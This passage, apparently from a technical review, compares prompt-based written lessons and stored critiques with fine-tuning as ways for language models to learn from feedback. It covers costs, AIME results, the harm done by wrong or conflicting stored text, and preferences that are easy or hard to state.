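*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes the most striking cost claim for written lessons. Its method starts as GRPO does, with the model attempting each of 100 mathematics problems five times and a program marking the attempts against the known answers. The model then summarizes the five attempts, explains why some succeeded and others failed, and writes a short lesson, whereas GRPO would change the weights. It adds the lesson to a list, or uses it to revise or delete an earlier one. If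 all five attempts are right or all are wrong, the model writes no lesson because there is nothing to compare. After three passes through the problems, the list goes into the prompt for every new problem.

This cost about $18 with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion weights. Cai and colleagues contrast this method with ReTool, a fine-tuning method that scored lower despite costing about $10,000 and using thousands of problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, before and after learning.

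| Model | What changed | Cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Weights (ReTool) | $10,000 | 29.6 → 67.0 | 23.1 → 49.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompt | $4 | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Prompt | $3 | 13.5 → 14.9 | 9.6 → 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Prompt | $18 | 80.0 → 82.7 | 67.9 → 73.3 |

DeepSeek was ahead of ReTool before it had any lessons in its prompt. Fine-tuning gained 37 and 26 points on models with 32 billion weights, while the lessons gained DeepSeek 4 and 6. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so DeepSeek's gains are about one extra problem in 2024 and one or two in 2025. The main reason to use the prompt is that it works with the strongest model on the market, which the clinic could not afford to fine-tune or may not be allowed to fine-tune.

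The experiment includes a label-free control, which many others lack. When Cai and colleagues hid the correct answers, so that DeepSeek had to judge its own attempts, it scored 80.7 and 68.9. Most of the small gain therefore came from the 100 answers. Lessons that the model wrote without attempting any problems did not help.

As with ALEC, the saving shrinks with use. Solving a problem costs about $0.02 with DeepSeek and the lessons, and $0.005 with the fine-tuned model if its computers are always busy. At those prices, fine-tuning would recover its $10,000 cost after some 665,000 problems, more than a clinic would ever have. ReTool's mathematics training also lowered the model's score on a web-search test from 31.9% to 18.3%. With written lessons, users can avoid this by leaving the mathematics lessons out of the prompt for other tasks.

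Hassell and colleagues compared lessons with the labelled cases they came from. Their model answers a labelled question, then sees the correct answer and writes a critique that explains the case and draws a broader point from it. For a new question, the prompt contains the five most similar cases with their critiques, a summary of all critiques, or both. They tested six models on four sets of personal choices and three sets of factual or logical questions.

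| Added to the prompt | Average gain over no memory |
|---|---|
| Five similar cases with the correct answers | 3.5 points |
| Summary of all critiques | 3.7 points |
| Five similar cases with critiques | 7.6 points |
| Both summary and cases with critiques | 8.1 points |

Adding critiques doubled the benefit of the retrieved cases without any new labels. The gain over cases with answers alone was much smaller for GPT-5, at 1.2 points for the combined version, perhaps because GPT-5 already generates such explanations without being given them. Models that reason at length before answering also wrote about a third less when the prompt included critiques, which partly offsets the longer prompt.

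### Wrong, irrelevant and conflicting text

A store of text can fill up, and a model has to reread everything in the prompt for every reply. The solution researchers have tested most is shortening the stored text. CIPHER's shortened text used fewer tokens than past edits and produced better drafts. In Hassell and colleagues' experiments, though, the summary alone was no better than five labelled cases, so condensing also loses information. Gallego's model had only eight files to choose from by the end of the longest run, and a list of thousands of file names would itself be too long to read easily.

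Retrieving the wrong text can be worse than retrieving none. When Zhao and colleagues shifted the answers in a six-example prompt so that each was paired with the wrong question, Llama's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, well below the 6.25 it got without examples. CIPHER merges five descriptions partly so that one bad match matters less. Compared with using the nearest description alone, merging lowered the edit distance by only 3% for summaries and 7% for emails, and differences that small could be chance.

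Stored mistakes are a more serious danger, because models follow them. Hassell and colleagues had a model write critiques supporting the wrong answer and put each one in the prompt for the question it was about. GPT-5's accuracy on true-or-false medical statements fell from 70% without a critique to 0.4% with a false one. A mistake about a question that is only similar would do less harm, but a mistake in a doctor's feedback could still affect the answers given to every patient who asks something similar.

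Using a model that follows critiques less readily does not solve the problem. Llama 4 Scout still got 27% of the medical statements right when given a false critique, but on personal choices it failed to follow correct critiques in 8 to 18% of cases, and it gained least from memory overall. Better ways of writing the lessons seem more promising. Hassell and colleagues make the critic restate the correct answer before it explains anything, because otherwise its explanation sometimes justified its own error. In tests by Cai and colleagues, lessons from five attempts at a problem gave 73.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 69.3% for lessons from one attempt. Stored text also lets a doctor read the rules and delete a bad one. Gao and colleagues and Gallego both mention this advantage, but neither tested how often people notice bad rules.

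Stored feedback can also conflict. When a user asked for a brutal roasting, Han's model sometimes insulted them and sometimes declined. The examples retrieved for that request included both refusals and ordinary compliance. In CIPHER's tests, summaries needed 20% more editing with a single style description for all documents than with no learning, because a style that suited one kind of document was wrong for another.

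Storing feedback separately by document type or by user worked in both studies that tried it. This doesn't help when two doctors want different replies to the same question. Gallego's model may rewrite a file when new feedback contradicts the old, but the file then follows whichever doctor commented last. The clinic would have to settle the disagreement itself, or apply each doctor's feedback only to that doctor's patients.

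### Preferences that fit in a sentence

Some preferences are easy to put into words. A doctor may want every reply to say when to seek urgent care, and once the prompt includes that instruction, more labels add nothing. Learning such a preference from feedback can also be quick. If it were one of 1,000 known rules, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify it. CIPHER's hidden preferences were short phrases and Gallego's criteria were written lists, so both methods only had to recover text that already existed. Their fast learning is therefore less surprising, and it is weak evidence that they would quickly learn preferences that are harder to put into words.

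The clinic should first ask its doctors to write down this kind of preference. In Gao and colleagues' tests, giving the model the true description of the preference reduced editing by 86% for summaries and 94% for emails, far more than CIPHER did by inferring it from edits. Learning from edits is useful for rules that doctors follow without noticing or never get round to stating.

Other preferences are hard to describe. A doctor may recognize the right tone for bad news without being able to define it, and people know which films they like better than they can explain why. Hassell and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison. In one of their tests, the model sorts items by written rules that are easy to misread, while the four sets of personal choices involve taste. The table shows results averaged over the three models that reason before answering.

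| Added to the prompt | Sorting by rules | Personal taste |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9% | 53.4% |
| Five similar cases with answers | 59.9% | 61.9% |
| Five similar cases with critiques | 73.0% | 64.8% |
| Summary of all critiques | 78.5% | 59.5% |

The written summary worked best for the rules, and the individual cases worked best for taste. This pattern is only suggestive, because one of the three models sorted better partly because the summary kept it from running out of space while reasoning, and the three models that don't reason at length gained nothing from the summary on the sorting test.

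Even the best result for taste, 64.8%, is closer to chance than to perfect accuracy. The 25 choices per user may be too few, or the five cases in the prompt may leave out too much of the information in those 25. A small scorer trained on the same 25 choices would help distinguish between these explanations, but Hassell and colleagues did not include one.
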